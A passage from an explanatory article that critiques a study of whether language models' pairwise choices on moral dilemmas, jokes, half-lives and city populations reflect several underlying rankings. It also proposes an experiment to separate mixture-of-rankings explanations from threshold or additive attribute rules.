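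The researchers also tested predictions on pairs that they had left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these votes at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. It improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the small gains to the models having close to one ranking on those tasks, but they also estimated more than two rankings for four of the seven models on city populations. If the extra rankings barely improve predictions, they are weak evidence that the models have several rankings there.

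### Whether several rankings explain the votes

Even where the mixture predicts better, the model may not be switching between rankings. The fit uses only the total votes on each pair, and a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings can produce exactly the same totals as an additive comparison of attributes, as in the earlier example of one person choosing between flats. The coin tosses don't change this, because they only reduce the weight of each ranking or attribute. The two moral outlooks in the fit could therefore be one judge weighing age against social status, a kind of comparison that Chawla and colleagues mention but do not test.

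The two parts of the study also give conflicting results in places. OLMo 3 has some of the largest violations of strong stochastic transitivity on half-lives, and Gemma 4 has significant violations on moral dilemmas, yet the mixture model finds only one ranking in each case. Unless the fit missed additional rankings, something other than switching between rankings must explain these violations.

City populations have one correct order, so several rankings of them can't reflect different values. Two of the rankings estimated for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put Denver third, but the most common one puts it 41st. Chawla and colleagues believe this is persistent confusion. It might be, but uncertainty about Denver's population could produce the same result, because the mixture can represent that uncertainty with one ranking that puts Denver high and another that puts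 it low. Similar uncertainty could add rankings to the moral and joke results, so the number of rankings does not measure how many values a model has.

Wasson and colleagues tested more directly whether a mixture of rankings could explain models' answers. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, compare moral violations. Each of the 60 sets of answers covered seven violations with a fixed wording and order. The majority choices fitted one ranking in 36 sets, but only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, so a mixture alone can't explain most of them. Position bias might explain some of the failures. In the example with a bonus of 3, it makes the shares add up to 2.19, above the limit of 2 for any mixture. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

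### An experiment that would separate the sources

The first step is to measure the vote shares for each pair, showing the options in both orders, using new labels for every question and keeping the results for each wording separate. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without the majorities forming a cycle, and in that case there is no cycle to explain. If the majorities do form a cycle and the shares around it add up to clearly more than 2, a mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation.

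If the total is below 2, the analyst needs to know which answers belong together. Language models allow a test that is impossible with people. The analyst can ask a model to explain how it will judge such questions, save that introduction, and start three separate conversations from it, one for each pair in a triple. The three answers share a starting point, but none can influence the others. If each introduction fixes the model's ranking, repeating this with many introductions gives the following cycle rates.

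| Source | Three answers from the same introduction | Three answers from different introductions |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, right 70% of the time | 21% | 21% |
| Three equally common rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, with 10% slips | 9% | 30% |
| One threshold rule that gives a cycle, with 10% slips | 73% | 73% |

A lower rate within introductions would be evidence of several rankings. If the rates are equal, the model might still draw a new ranking for each answer after seeing the pair, and the analyst could not distinguish this from some attribute rules using vote totals alone. The analyst should also check that the vote shares match those from ordinary questions, since asking for an explanation might change how the model chooses.

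Varying the attributes would help to identify such a rule. In the moral dilemmas, for example, the analyst could describe people by exact age and number of dependants, then widen the age gap in small steps while the number of dependants favours the opposite choice. If the choices really form a cycle, a sudden reversal would suggest a threshold rule, while a gradual reversal would suggest an additive difference model.

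She could then fit both kinds of model to the same votes and predict choices between people with new combinations of age and dependants. Chawla and colleagues' mixture gives each item its own scores, so it has no scores for a new person. For a fair comparison, each ranking's scores would need to depend on the attributes too. If both models then predict equally well, she cannot tell from the votes which one is right.
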